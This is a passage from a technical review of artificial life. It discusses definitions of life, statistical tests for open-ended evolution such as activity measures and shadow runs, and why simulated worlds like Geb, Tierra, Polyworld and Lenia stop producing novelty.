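The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela reached a similar conclusion by defining life as autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which keep the network running and form its boundary. A cell does this when it makes the membrane that holds it together, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than factories.

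In 1977 Milan Zeleny simulated such a system on a grid with about twenty rules. A catalyst turns pairs of simple molecules into links, which join into a chain and close around the catalyst as a membrane. Simple molecules can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and unattached links cannot. When part of the membrane decays, the links trapped inside can repair the gap. Boden notes that neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered this simulation alive, because they held that a living system has to produce itself in physical space. In *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, Dorin (1996) accepts the same condition and so sets a different goal for life-like software.

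Autopoiesis is also a stricter standard than its use in simulations may suggest. Kruszewski and Mikolov call their self-maintaining structures autopoietic, but these have no membrane. Maturana and Varela did not count similar networks of chemical reactions as autopoietic, because the walls of a container set their boundaries, not the network itself. Patterns in Flow-Lenia do hold together as compact bodies, but in the basic version they only rearrange existing matter without making parts.

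Boden would still call a frozen spore alive if its metabolism had stopped but could restart, but Maturana and Varela, who defend autopoiesis, consider a system dead once it stops producing itself.

### Organisation and evolution

Christopher Langton, who named the field, thought that life was "a property of the organization of matter" and that the kind of matter was irrelevant. Boden reports two arguments that Langton and Ray made for virtual life. The first is that it isn't wholly immaterial, since it runs on computers that need power, but needing power satisfies only the weakest of Boden's three senses of metabolism. The second, more serious argument is that the criteria for life are abstract. Unlike metabolism, self-organisation, reproduction and evolution can all be described without mentioning any particular material.

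*Artificial Life*, a paper that contrasts synthetic with virtual systems, argues that a virtual organism is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. It allows that a synthetic organism made of unfamiliar materials could be alive if it interacted with the real world in the right ways. But a simulated calculator really does calculate, so the disagreement is about whether being alive is more like being hot or like calculating.

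Someone could accept that digital reproduction is real and still deny that digital metabolism is. When a program such as those in the Z80 experiments copies itself, bytes change in the computer's memory and a second copy exists, so the program really reproduces, just as a calculator really does arithmetic. When a norn eats, a few numbers change but no food is consumed.

Others define life by Darwinian evolution. By that standard, a virtual population could count as alive whatever it was made of, as long as its members reproduced with inherited variation and selection acted on the differences. Boden acknowledges that evolution explains so much in biology that it may belong in the definition, but she raises several difficulties. Individual animals don't evolve, so a lion would count as alive only because of the population it came from. Mules are awkward cases because they are usually sterile.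 A population that stopped evolving would no longer count as living, or would at best be dormant. Twelve populations of Hintze's self-copying networks evolved to copy themselves perfectly and then stopped changing, and it would be odd to say that they then lost whatever life they had.

Maturana and Varela add that evolution requires reproduction, which requires a unit that already exists. They suggest that the first cells may have been unable to reproduce and divided only when something broke them apart. If so, life existed before evolution. This is a claim about history, but chemists could at least test whether such cells are possible.

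### What experiments could settle

Experiments can also test many of the other claims. A researcher can cut a hole in a simulated membrane to see whether it closes, or remove one ingredient to see whether a chemical cycle stops. Comparing worlds with different energy rules can show whether scarcity speeds up evolution, and starting from random materials can show whether a metabolism needs a designer. A laboratory could satisfy Boden's strictest condition by making a chemical system that built and maintained its own body. Boden accepts that such a system would be alive even if its chemistry were unfamiliar, though carbon may be the only element versatile enough.

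No measurement can establish that a virtual creature is alive if people disagree about what would count as being alive. Silverman and Bullock (2004) ask what would make strong artificial life an empirical project, and look to artificial intelligence for a model. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that any physical system that can manipulate symbols in the right way has the means for intelligent action, and that a suitably programmed computer is such a system. Researchers could test this by checking whether computers behaved intelligently. A parallel proposal for life would need an agreed sign of being alive, but Boden and Langton could agree about every event in a simulation and still disagree about whether anything in it was alive.

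## Statistical tests of open-ended evolution

It is easier to measure whether evolution in a simulation is still producing anything new than to settle whether its creatures are alive. The main test comes from *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998). It needs only a record of which genes, genotypes or species existed at each time, so researchers can apply it to both simulated worlds and fossils. Geb, a simulated world whose agents have evolving neural networks, has passed it.

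### Measuring persistence

The test assumes that useful innovations tend to stay in use and useless ones tend to disappear. The researcher first chooses which components to count, which can be genes, whole genomes or species. Each component i has a counter, called its activity aᵢ, which rises by one in every time step in which the component exists. An absent component contributes nothing, but if it returns, its count resumes from the old value.

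Four quantities summarise the counters. Diversity, D, is the number of components present. The others are:

total activity = sum of aᵢ over the components present

mean activity = total activity / D

new activity = (sum of aᵢ over components that have just become significant) / D

A component becomes significant when it has lasted too long for luck to be the likely reason. In the example below, this happens when its activity reaches 3:

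| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gene B | 1 | 2 | absent | absent | 3 |
| Gene C | absent | absent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

At step 5, for example, genes B and C both reach 3, so new activity is (3 + 3)/3 = 2.

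Open-ended evolution requires both new activity and growth in total activity. If this population kept the same three genes forever, its total activity would rise by three at every step, but its new activity would fall to zero. If it lost each gene soon after the gene became significant, new activity would continue but total activity would stop growing.

### The shadow run

Some genes last a long time by chance. To find out how long, Bedau and colleagues pair each simulation with a shadow run, whose members only carry a genome, reproduce and die. Each time a creature is born in the real run, a random member of the shadow population reproduces, and each time a creature dies, a random member dies. The two runs have the same population size and mutation rate, but genes in the shadow run last only by chance.

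The researchers then compare how common each level of activity is in the two runs. Low levels are relatively more common in the shadow run, and high levels in the real run. They count new activity in a narrow band around the level that is equally common in both. In one run, this level was 210,000 and the band was 170,000 to 250,000. They also subtract the shadow run's activity from the real run's and treat only the remainder as evidence of adaptation.

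### Three classes of evolution

Bedau and colleagues sort evolving systems into three classes:

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadow runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

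In Echo, John Holland's simulated world, agents fight, trade and mate, and they reproduce once they have collected enough resources to copy their genomes. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and the resources agents needed for upkeep. Without mutation, there was usually only one genotype. With very high mutation, almost every child had a new genotype, and good ones could not spread. At mutation rates between these extremes, useful innovations kept appearing, but diversity never rose without limit.

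A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if M(t)/t does not approach zero as t grows, where M(t) is the highest value the quantity has reached by time t. A quantity that grows as √t counts as bounded even though it has no ceiling, because its ratio falls toward zero, from 0.001 after a million steps to 0.0001 after a hundred million. In practice, researchers judge from a graph whether a curve is still rising.

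The fossil data covered 7,111 families of organisms in one set and 3,358 families of marine animals in another. Diversity rose in both despite mass extinctions. The comparison with Echo was not entirely equal, because Bedau and colleagues had no shadow run for the Earth and instead assumed that any family that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted. More fossils are also available from recent periods than from older ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. They acknowledge this bias but leave measuring it to later work.

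### How Geb works

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon describes Geb as a world in which all selection comes from what agents do to one another. It has no food or energy budget. The world is a 20-by-20 grid with opposite edges joined, and each square holds at most one agent. An agent has five built-in actions: reproduce with the agent in front, kill the agent in front, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise and move forward. A child appears in the square beyond its parent's partner, or replaces the partner if that square is occupied.

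Each agent's network grows during its life from rules in its genome. Every neuron has a label made of 0s and 1s. A newborn has a chain of three neurons. The last is an output labelled 01, which triggers reproduction. At each step, the program finds the rule that best matches the start of a neuron's label. The rule can relabel the neuron, delete it or add a second one, and it specifies some of the connections. For example, a rule could relabel an output from 00 to 101, which would make it turn the agent anticlockwise. A network can have up to 20 neurons, and all connections have the same strength, so evolution changes only the architecture.

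Agents receive input only from the network outputs of other agents in the surrounding seven-by-seven area, and nearer agents have more influence. The first digit of an input's label selects the left or right side, and the remaining digits select the outputs to read. An input labelled 10011, for instance, reads outputs on the right whose labels begin with 0011. Outputs whose labels begin with 00 trigger no action, but other agents can still read them. Geb therefore has a built-in channel through which agents could evolve to communicate.

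### Circling killers and rebels

In every run, the first species to dominate turned in one direction while trying to both kill and reproduce. These agents read one another's non-action outputs, which kept them spinning quickly. An attacker had to time its approach exactly or spiral in faster than its target was turning. The circling agents also mated with their victims just before killing them, and the child usually appeared beyond the victim, out of the killer's path.

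Other agents, which Channon calls rebels, evolved to turn towards members of the dominant species and hold that direction while trying to kill and reproduce. Channon traced this behaviour in one rebel's network, whose inputs matched the outputs that the circling agents used to keep one another active. The rebel took most of its input from the right and turned clockwise, so it could quickly face an enemy on that side.

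These outputs were a cue for the rebels, since a circling agent gains nothing by revealing itself to an attacker. They may have been a signal among the circling agents, if selection preserved the outputs because they kept neighbours spinning. A test in which agents lost access to these outputs would help settle this, but Channon does not report one.

Later shifts in the numbers of agents killing and reproducing suggested that further species had evolved. But their networks were too complicated to interpret, so Channon used statistics to test whether evolution was continuing.

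### Geb's results and a better shadow

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to show unbounded evolution by this test. He counted parts only from growth rules that agents used to build their networks, and every 1,000 steps he recorded which parts were present. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive.

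Geb passed the test in a different way from the fossil record. Its mean activity kept rising, but its diversity could not grow without limit because there were at most 400 agents with 20 neurons each. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned that unbounded mean activity would also make total activity unbounded, but they had never observed a case. Three of Channon's 20 runs did not fit the pattern. In two, the population almost died out, and in the third, a harmful mutation spread and agents stopped reproducing.

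Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow population drifts away from the real one, so after millions of steps it no longer shows what chance would do to the genes that now exist. A few very old genes can also dominate the mean. For example, if one gene has an activity of 1,000,000 and 49 others have 1,000 each, the mean is 20,980. The median would avoid this problem, but Geb's median activity rose in the shadow too, and the difference between the two runs did not clearly grow. Channon judged the first result inconclusive.

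In the improved test, the program replaces the shadow population with a copy of the real one after every snapshot. Selection in the shadow is then random for 1,000 steps, until the next snapshot. Channon compares the two populations gene by gene:

change in activity = (1 if the gene is in the real run, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is in the shadow, otherwise 0)

If a gene is present in the real run at ten snapshots in a row, but chance removes it from the shadow at four of them, its adaptive activity is 4. A gene that survives in both runs at every snapshot gets 0. This measure could undercount a useful gene that was too common to disappear in 1,000 steps, but Channon found that even the longest-lasting genes often vanished from the shadow.

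A gene with no effect is as likely to lose activity as to gain it, so the most negative value in a run indicates how much a gene's activity can change by chance. No gene in 20 new runs fell as low as −30. Channon therefore counted a gene as significant when its activity reached +30, and counted it as new only at that moment. In 15 of the 20 runs, total, mean and median activity all kept rising and new activity stayed positive. In the other five, the population nearly died out or stopped reproducing.

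This is good evidence that selection in Geb kept adding useful genes for millions of steps, but the statistics don't show what those genes do. A long series of small improvements in turning and killing would be enough to pass the test, and no part of it measures language. Reproduction was built into Geb, both as an action and as a connection in every newborn's network. Channon also considers it a significant weakness that the agents are hard to understand, and suggests evolving their bodies as well so that people can see what they are doing.

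### Attempts to fool the test

Stout and Spector (2005), in *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, tried to make obviously unlifelike systems pass a test for unbounded evolution. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* lists their attempts. Some populations changed only by chance, some evolved under a fixed score, and others evolved under a score that changed at regular intervals. None showed unbounded evolution.

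Stout and Spector found that simple scores produced a trade-off between innovation and persistence. Under a fixed score, a population can run out of improvements. Changing the score makes new improvements possible, but old ones may become useless and disappear. To pass the test, a system must keep making new adaptations useful while preserving the value of earlier ones. Stout and Spector also considered Channon's gene-by-gene comparison particularly important to the test's reliability.

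Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* had reported more success in 1999 with a very simple model. Parasites with 32-bit genomes spread across a grid of unchanging hosts. A parasite could displace its neighbour if it matched the neighbour's host at least as well. Maley stopped the model when half the grid was full. Until then, diversity and mean activity grew and new activity was positive. Maley argued that the model technically passed, but that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an example of open-ended evolution.

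Channon rejects this result because the model had less new activity than its shadow and Maley had measured only its early growth. Even so, it is hard to decide when to measure, because diversity naturally rises while a world is filling up. Maley suggests that life on Earth may still be in this phase, since it leaves most of the available sunlight unused. If so, the fossil record covers only the time before a limit is reached, so it cannot show that there is no limit.

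Maley also found that the test can miss adaptation. In another model, hosts evolved defences and parasites evolved ways around them. When a successful mutation spread on one side, selection favoured a response on the other that made the mutation useless. Genotypes therefore had lower mean activity than in the shadow, although selection was strong. Maley proposed counting genotypes that spread unusually fast as well as those that last. This matters for worlds such as Geb, where agents adapt mainly to one another.

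### The Tokyo types and a five-step procedure

The Tokyo classification, which came out of workshops held after the one in York, divides open-ended evolution into four types. Type 1 is the continuing appearance of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. Type 2 is continuing improvement in the ability to evolve. Type 3 is a continuing series of major transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. Type 4 is semantic evolution, in which meanings evolve.

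In 2024 Channon set out a procedure for type 1, which he considers a necessary foundation for types 2 and 3:

| Step | What the researcher does | Artificial systems that had succeeded by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether total activity keeps rising, without a shadow | Geb and Pichler's computational ecosystem |
| 2 | Runs a regularly reset shadow and calculates adaptive activity | Not a pass-or-fail step |
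| 3 | Checks whether adaptive total and median activity keep rising and new activity stays positive | Geb |
| 4 | Checks whether the ceilings on diversity and complexity rise when the world's limits are raised | Geb |
| 5 | Measures how fast those ceilings rise | Geb's complexity rises only very slowly |

In this procedure, an entity counts as an "interesting" new kind if it contains a newly significant gene, so novelty that brings no advantage does not count.

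de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied steps 1 to 3 to a world called the Tree of Life Simulation. Its agents have no neural networks. They inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and energy storage, along with sensors that determine which other agents they can detect and eat. Cloning is built in. The researchers treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a separate gene, and ran the world 20 times for two million steps.

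Before the researchers subtracted the shadow's activity, total activity seemed to keep rising in eight of the 20 runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. After the subtraction, none of the runs passed, including the eight that had looked promising. New activity was almost always zero, and total and median activity fell below zero.

The world may have failed partly because of what the researchers counted. If mutation keeps reintroducing a poor trait value, that value loses a point each time selection removes it and chance does not, so total activity could fall even while the population adapts. Very negative scores also raise the threshold for significance, which makes new activity harder to detect. De Pinho and Sinapayen say the world might pass if they counted individuals or species instead. They also classified the curves by eye and recommend a more systematic method.

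### Measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecology

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, offer a set of measures that do not need a shadow run. They first filter the population by keeping only components whose descendants survive for a substantial number of generations. They then measure four things:

- Change is the number of components that were not in the previous filtered set.
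- Novelty is the number that have never been in any filtered set before.
- Complexity is that of the most complex component, by a measure suited to the system.
- Ecology is the diversity of the filtered set, which is higher when there are many components and none dominates.

Comparing change with novelty helps to identify cycles. Suppose the filter keeps genotypes A and B at one check, A and C at the next, and B and C at the one after. Change is 1 at both later checks, but novelty is 1 when C appears and 0 when B returns. A population that kept rotating among the same three genotypes would keep showing change but no further novelty.

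Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on Avida, the world of self-copying programs, and on a family of abstract fitness functions. The results agreed with what they already knew about both systems. Researchers can also apply the filter to many systems without writing a special shadow for each.

Channon objects that a component can persist without being useful. Even in a population that changes only by chance, some lineages last for many generations and would pass the filter. He thinks a filter that could remove these lineages is promising, but he does not accept persistence alone as a substitute for a shadow run. The four measures may still be more informative than total activity in some cases, because they can show that a population is becoming more diverse without becoming more complex, or the reverse.

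### Deciding what to count

All of these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what the components are. According to Taylor and colleagues, David Ackley argued at the York workshop that such measures would miss major transitions. If a researcher counts single cells and those cells evolve into animals, the animals do not appear in the record as a new kind of component. Ackley wanted researchers to define only a world's physics and chemistry, and then detect larger units from patterns in the data.

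Bedau and colleagues had already identified this problem, but were unsure how serious it would be in practice. They expected a major innovation to leave traces at several levels. The origin of multicellular life, for example, would show up as a burst of new activity in a record of cell types. This reply is reasonable when the new units are made of ones the researcher already counts, but it helps less when the innovation is a new kind of behaviour or a new use for an existing gene.

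Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as programs and copy one another. Its replicators evolved a range of innovations in an arms race with parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham first applied general measures of evolutionary activity, then designed specific ones to analyse some of these innovations. They argue that any study of open-endedness will need both stages, since a system that keeps producing new kinds of things may produce some that an existing measure cannot detect (summarised in Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024, *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*).

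A drawback of their argument is that a researcher who designs a measure after seeing an innovation can describe that innovation better, but cannot use the measure as an impartial test of whether the system is open-ended. General measures are still necessary for comparing worlds, though such comparison has barely begun. In the same special issue, Norman Packard and John McCaskill report that new activity stayed positive in several versions of Genelife, a cellular automaton whose live cells carry genomes, but this meets only one of the conditions for unbounded evolution. Bedau recommends applying the same measures to a set of candidate systems to find out which models and measures make good standards.

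### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any system that produces a sequence of things that an observer tries to predict. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The definition does not refer to genes or survival.

Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The output is novel if, for any fixed t, there are always later items that the observer predicts less well. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the error falls as the observer sees more of the earlier items. A system that repeats itself is not novel. Random static on a screen is not learnable, because an observer who has watched it for an hour predicts the next image no better than one who has watched for a minute.

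The definition does not require choosing components, but the result depends on the observer. Channon could not understand Geb's later networks, so Geb might not be learnable for a person watching its agents. A program that analysed its genomes might still find patterns that helped it predict later genomes.

The definition also does not require anything to be useful, so even a random walk is open-ended if error is measured as the average squared error. Suppose a point moves one unit left or right at random at each step. The best prediction of its future position is its current one, and a prediction made at step t for step T has an average squared error of T − t. At step 100, the error is 1 for step 101 and 400 for step 500, so the movement is novel because later positions are harder to predict. By step 400, the error for step 500 has fallen to 100, so the movement is also learnable. Genomes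 that drift without selection can behave in much the same way for a long time, so a researcher using this definition would still need a shadow run to show that the novelty was adaptive.

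## Why runs level off, and what more scale buys

In most simulated worlds, new kinds of organism appear early and then stop appearing, even though mutation continues. Geb is an exception. Researchers disagree about whether the worlds that level off lack some necessary feature or are just too small.

### Three records of levelling off

Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, produced a variety of new forms early on. To find out whether its programs also became more complex, Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, estimated how much of each program matters to its behaviour:

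C = ℓ − log₃₂ n

Here ℓ is the program's length, n is the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way, and 32 is the number of possible instructions. If 10 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything and the other 70 could not change, n is 32¹⁰ and C is 70, because useless code adds to a program's length but not to its complexity.

Standish took programs from one run of six billion instructions, tested them against one another in pairs, and sorted them by behaviour into 26 types. The simulator gave longer programs more processing time, so their length did not put them at a disadvantage, and programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. But the original 80-instruction program had a complexity of about 70, and none of the nine types that appeared after the first 2.4 billion instructions exceeded 44. One of these, 397 instructions long, had a complexity of 34.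 Standish notes that this was a fairly short run and that complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused code.

In Polyworld, selection first raised complexity and then held it steady. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, began ten runs with agents that would die out unless they evolved. They paired each run with a shadow run and measured the complexity of a brain's activity as

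C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | the other neurons)

where H(X) is the variety in the activity of the whole network, in bits, and each term in the sum is the part of one neuron's activity that the others do not predict. Take three neurons that are each on half the time. If they fire independently, C is 3 − 3 = 0. If they always fire together, C is 1. If two fire independently and the third fires only when exactly one of them does, C is 2. The measure is therefore high when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

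Over the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose faster in populations under selection than in those drifting randomly. It then levelled off in the selected populations, and by about step 7,000 the drifting populations had overtaken them. The drifting populations stayed ahead, averaging about 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that the selected agents had found a "good enough" way to live, so most further changes were harmful and selection removed them.

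The networks were capable of more complexity than they reached in ordinary runs. When the researchers selected agents for complexity itself, it reached about 0.9, but the agents only spun around. Three of the ten ordinary runs also jumped to a higher level after step 20,000, so a run that had levelled off by step 15,000 could still rise later.

*Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) describes runs that ended with one pattern taking over. Chan used a version of Lenia in which patterns carried their own genes, copied themselves and competed for space on a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells. A pattern that grows without limit can wipe out all the others, so in half of the settings the program altered the genes deep inside any large pattern, which tended to slow its growth.

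| Penalty for large patterns | Mutation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal | Copies of the first species filled the world, with no sign of further evolution |
| Off | High | Diverse patterns evolved, then a flickering mass covered the world |
| On | Normal | Some new patterns evolved, then everything died out or patterns that grow in lines took over |
| On | High | Patterns that grow in lines took over quickly |

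The line-growing patterns avoided the penalty, presumably because a thin line has no deep interior. Conserving matter, as Flow-Lenia does, prevents unlimited growth, but it may not preserve diversity. Chan reports a Flow-Lenia run that began with 144 species and ended with a few species and alliances in control.

### Raising the limits in Geb

Geb's activity statistics kept rising for millions of steps, but its world had room for only 400 agents with up to 20 neurons each. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) raised both limits to see whether agents would become more complex. He used square worlds with sides of 10, 20, 40 and 80 cells, and limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160 neurons. He ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times, and some runs took years. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in building its network,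 and recorded the highest value in the population, averaged over steps two million to three million.

When Channon raised only one limit, complexity approached a ceiling. When he raised both together, it kept rising throughout the range he tested, but only with the logarithm of scale:

C = a + b log S

Doubling the scale S adds the same amount, b log 2, whether the world is small or large. Doubling the length of the world's sides also quadruples its area, so the resources grow quickly:

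| World | Maximum agents | Neuron limit per agent | Maximum neurons in the world | Total gain in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 40 | 64,000 | g |
| 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 80 | 512,000 | 2g |
| 160 × 160 | 25,600 | 160 | 4,096,000 | 3g, if the trend continues |

Each further gain of the same size takes eight times as many neurons, even if the runs do not have to be longer, so ten such gains would take about a billion times as many.

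Channon also fitted a curve that covers unequal limits. For a world with sides of length L and a limit of N neurons, it can be written as

C = a + b log[LN/(L + N)]

With L and N both at 20, the fraction in brackets is 10. Doubling both raises it to 20. Raising N alone to 160 raises it only to 17.8, and no value of N brings it to 20. If a and b stay the same, adding any number of neurons therefore helps less than doubling both limits once. This is probably because a small population cannot find and keep many useful genes, and a small network has no room to use them.

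Channon argues that the ceilings rule out two trivial explanations. One is that larger networks simply accumulate useless genes, in which case raising the neuron limit alone should have been enough. The other is that larger populations simply offer more chances to find an unusually complex agent, in which case raising the world's size alone should have been enough. But the two effects could work together, since larger networks might allow more extreme accidents and larger populations might contain more of them. In many distributions, the highest of n random values grows with the logarithm of n, the pattern Channon found. Counting only genes that had outlasted a shadow run would help to exclude this possibility.

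The logarithmic relationship is also uncertain, because the scale varied by a factor of at most eight. Suppose complexity were 8 at the smallest scale and 14 at eight times that scale. At two and four times the smallest scale, a logarithmic curve would give 10 and 12, and a power law 9.6 and 11.6. Variation between runs would make the two curves hard to distinguish. But at a million times the smallest scale, the logarithmic curve would give about 48 and the power law about 330.

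Channon thinks logarithmic growth in complexity with scale would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than anyone has yet seen in artificial life. He expects that complexity would have to grow faster than that to produce anything comparable to nature. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) is more optimistic, and compares artificial life to neural networks before 2012, when a network called AlexNet transformed the field by combining existing methods with far more computing power. The analogy is loose, because AlexNet had a clear task and an error to reduce. According to the same paper, researchers usually use extra computers for separate runs or isolated populations, which gives the agents no additional neighbours to compete or cooperate with.

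Scale can also make an existing possibility more reliable, as it did for "mining" in the world of Bejjani and colleagues.

### Worlds too simple to reward more

A common explanation for levelling off is that organisms run out of new opportunities in their world. Standish applies this explanation to both Tierra and Avida. Avida's programs became more complex when they were rewarded for solving problems, but researchers chose those problems, so this remedy works only as long as someone keeps adding new ones.

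Ray let Tierra's programs live on a network of real computers, hoping they would evolve complexity that nobody had to write. According to Standish, the programs evolved to stay multicellular despite mutation, but their complexity did not grow as hoped. OpenLife, whose agents run on language models, uses the internet in a similar way. Masumori and colleagues suggest that lifelike behaviour becomes possible when memory, parallel processes, continuous perception, an energy constraint and a livable environment are all present. They introduced all five together, so their experiment does not show which ones matter.

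Organisms can also give one another new problems. Taylor, in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, explains that a population with fixed standards of success will eventually reach a peak and stop, however good it is at evolving. Competition between species can keep moving the peak. Geb, the main success for this remedy, relies entirely on such competition. But competition sustains evolution only if new rivals remain possible. Chan's patterns also competed with one another, and one kind won.

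The biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria suggests that a simple environment alone may not explain why runs level off. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Nearly every day since then, researchers have moved 1% of each population into fresh broth with the same small amount of sugar. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that the bacteria were still getting better at competing with their ancestor after 50,000 generations. A curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off.

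The gains slowed. On the fitted curve, each further gain of the same percentage eventually requires multiplying the number of generations by the same factor, much as each gain in Geb requires multiplying the number of neurons by the same factor. But evolution did not stop, and after about 31,000 generations one population evolved to feed on citrate, which had been in the broth from the beginning. Polyworld's runs lasted only about 400 generations, so some of its plateaus might have ended in longer runs.

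The bacteria also had the advantages of large populations, which never fell below millions of cells, and an ancestor with more than 4,000 genes, the product of billions of years of evolution. The experiment measured fitness, which can rise without the organisms becoming more complex. It shows that organisms can keep improving for a very long time in a constant environment if they are complex enough.

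### Selection that discards stepping stones

Evolution often reaches a complex trait through earlier traits, called stepping stones, that were useful for something else or not obviously useful. Strong competition can remove stepping stones before they lead to a complex trait. In Polyworld, selection suppressed most change once the agents were doing well. Selection can even remove variation, as when Hintze's networks evolved to copy themselves perfectly.

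One remedy is a minimal criterion. Every individual that meets a fixed standard may reproduce, and exceeding it brings no advantage. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test this idea along with three other proposed conditions for open-ended evolution. Its creatures are coloured shapes controlled by neural networks. Each creature explores the world and has one chance to settle. It succeeds, and may later reproduce, if its colours match those of the place it chose.

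Settled creatures become part of the environment, so one with a new colour pattern creates a new place for others to match. An unusual creature doesn't have to outdo the common ones. Soros and Stanley found that evolution in Chromaria stagnated when they removed one of their four conditions. This suggests that the condition mattered in that world, but it doesn't show that the four are enough to keep evolution going indefinitely. Chromaria's novelty also consists largely of new colours, new shapes and the ability to find matching places, which is nothing close to language or metabolism.

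### Fixed building blocks

Taylor argues that the usual discussion of selection and variation explains only one of three kinds of novelty:

| Kind | What is new | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A new combination within the existing possibilities | A species with a different number of vertebrae |
| Expansive | A new instance of a familiar kind of thing, which opens up further possibilities | A chemical that no metabolism has used before |
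| Transformational | A new kind of thing altogether | The first winged flight or the first visual system |

A world can produce exploratory novelty for longer than anyone could run it. If each of 22,000 weights in a network could take only two values, there would be 2²²⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, but in Bejjani and colleagues' world they would all choose among the same nine actions. A larger population searches these networks more thoroughly but doesn't add any actions.

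In Taylor's view, transformational novelty often depends on parts with several properties. A structure selected for one property may later become useful for another. Taylor considers physical experiments the most impressive artificial examples. In one, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would oscillate, but one circuit instead worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It had no purpose-built radio sensor, but its wires responded to radio waves, as real wires do. A wire in an ordinary simulation has only the properties its programmer gave it.

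Another route is composition, in which parts acquire new functions through their arrangement, as instructions do in a program. Taylor notes that Geb's neural networks work this way, but the simulator still controls how they grow and reproduce. In Tierra, selection comes from interactions between programs, but their environment is very poor.

The proposed remedy is to make a world's physics richer or to let organisms draw on outside resources such as the internet. Nobody has yet shown that this produces a steady supply of transformational novelty in software. Richer physics also requires more computation per time step, so the world has to be smaller or run for less time. Taylor's categories are also hard to test, because whether something counts as a new kind depends on how the observer first described the system.

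### Learning within a lifetime

Another remedy is to let agents learn during their lives. Zhang, Risi and Darlow suggest in *Petri Dish NCA* that learning by gradient descent could take artificial life further, because it can adjust millions of parameters efficiently. But learning does not guarantee this, since the complexity of Polyworld's creatures levelled off even though their neural connections changed throughout life.

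Petri Dish NCA places up to 15 neural networks on a grid of up to 256 by 256 cells. Each network produces an attack vector and a defence vector, which are lists of numbers, in every cell it occupies. Its strength there depends on how closely its attack matches its opponents' defences. The program converts the strengths into shares of the cell with the same kind of formula that turns an agent's outputs into action probabilities. If two networks have strengths of 1 and 0, they get 73% and 27%. A network whose share falls below 40% loses the cell. As the simulation runs, each network i learns to reduce

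Lᵢ = −log(total of its shares across the grid)

and so to gain territory. In early experiments, some networks formed pairs that grew and shrank together, and others produced spiral waves. Zhang and colleagues report that behaviour became richer on larger grids. They present these results as preliminary, and no network has offspring, so the system tests learning without evolution.

A run can also stop producing anything interesting. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that these worlds often freeze, turn into noise or end up with one network everywhere. With the original settings, a world was mostly noise after 50,000 steps and was still mostly noise after 100,000.

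Darlow's *Digital Ecosystems* describes a 2026 version that people can adjust in a web browser while five networks compete. In one session, Darlow drew walls and found that the networks settled along them and used them to protect their territory. In another, Darlow relaxed the rule for holding a cell, and networks that had been separated by clear borders began to share space in a fine chequered pattern.

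The designers of Sakana AI's platform built in much of its stability, although the company's announcement, *Digital Ecosystems*, credits learning with stabilising the whole system. The networks learn to improve a score that gives extra weight to the weakest species and rewards equal populations. If a species nearly dies out, the program replants it in five places. Darlow acknowledges that this is coexistence with a safety net and that the observations are qualitative, without repeated runs to support them statistically.

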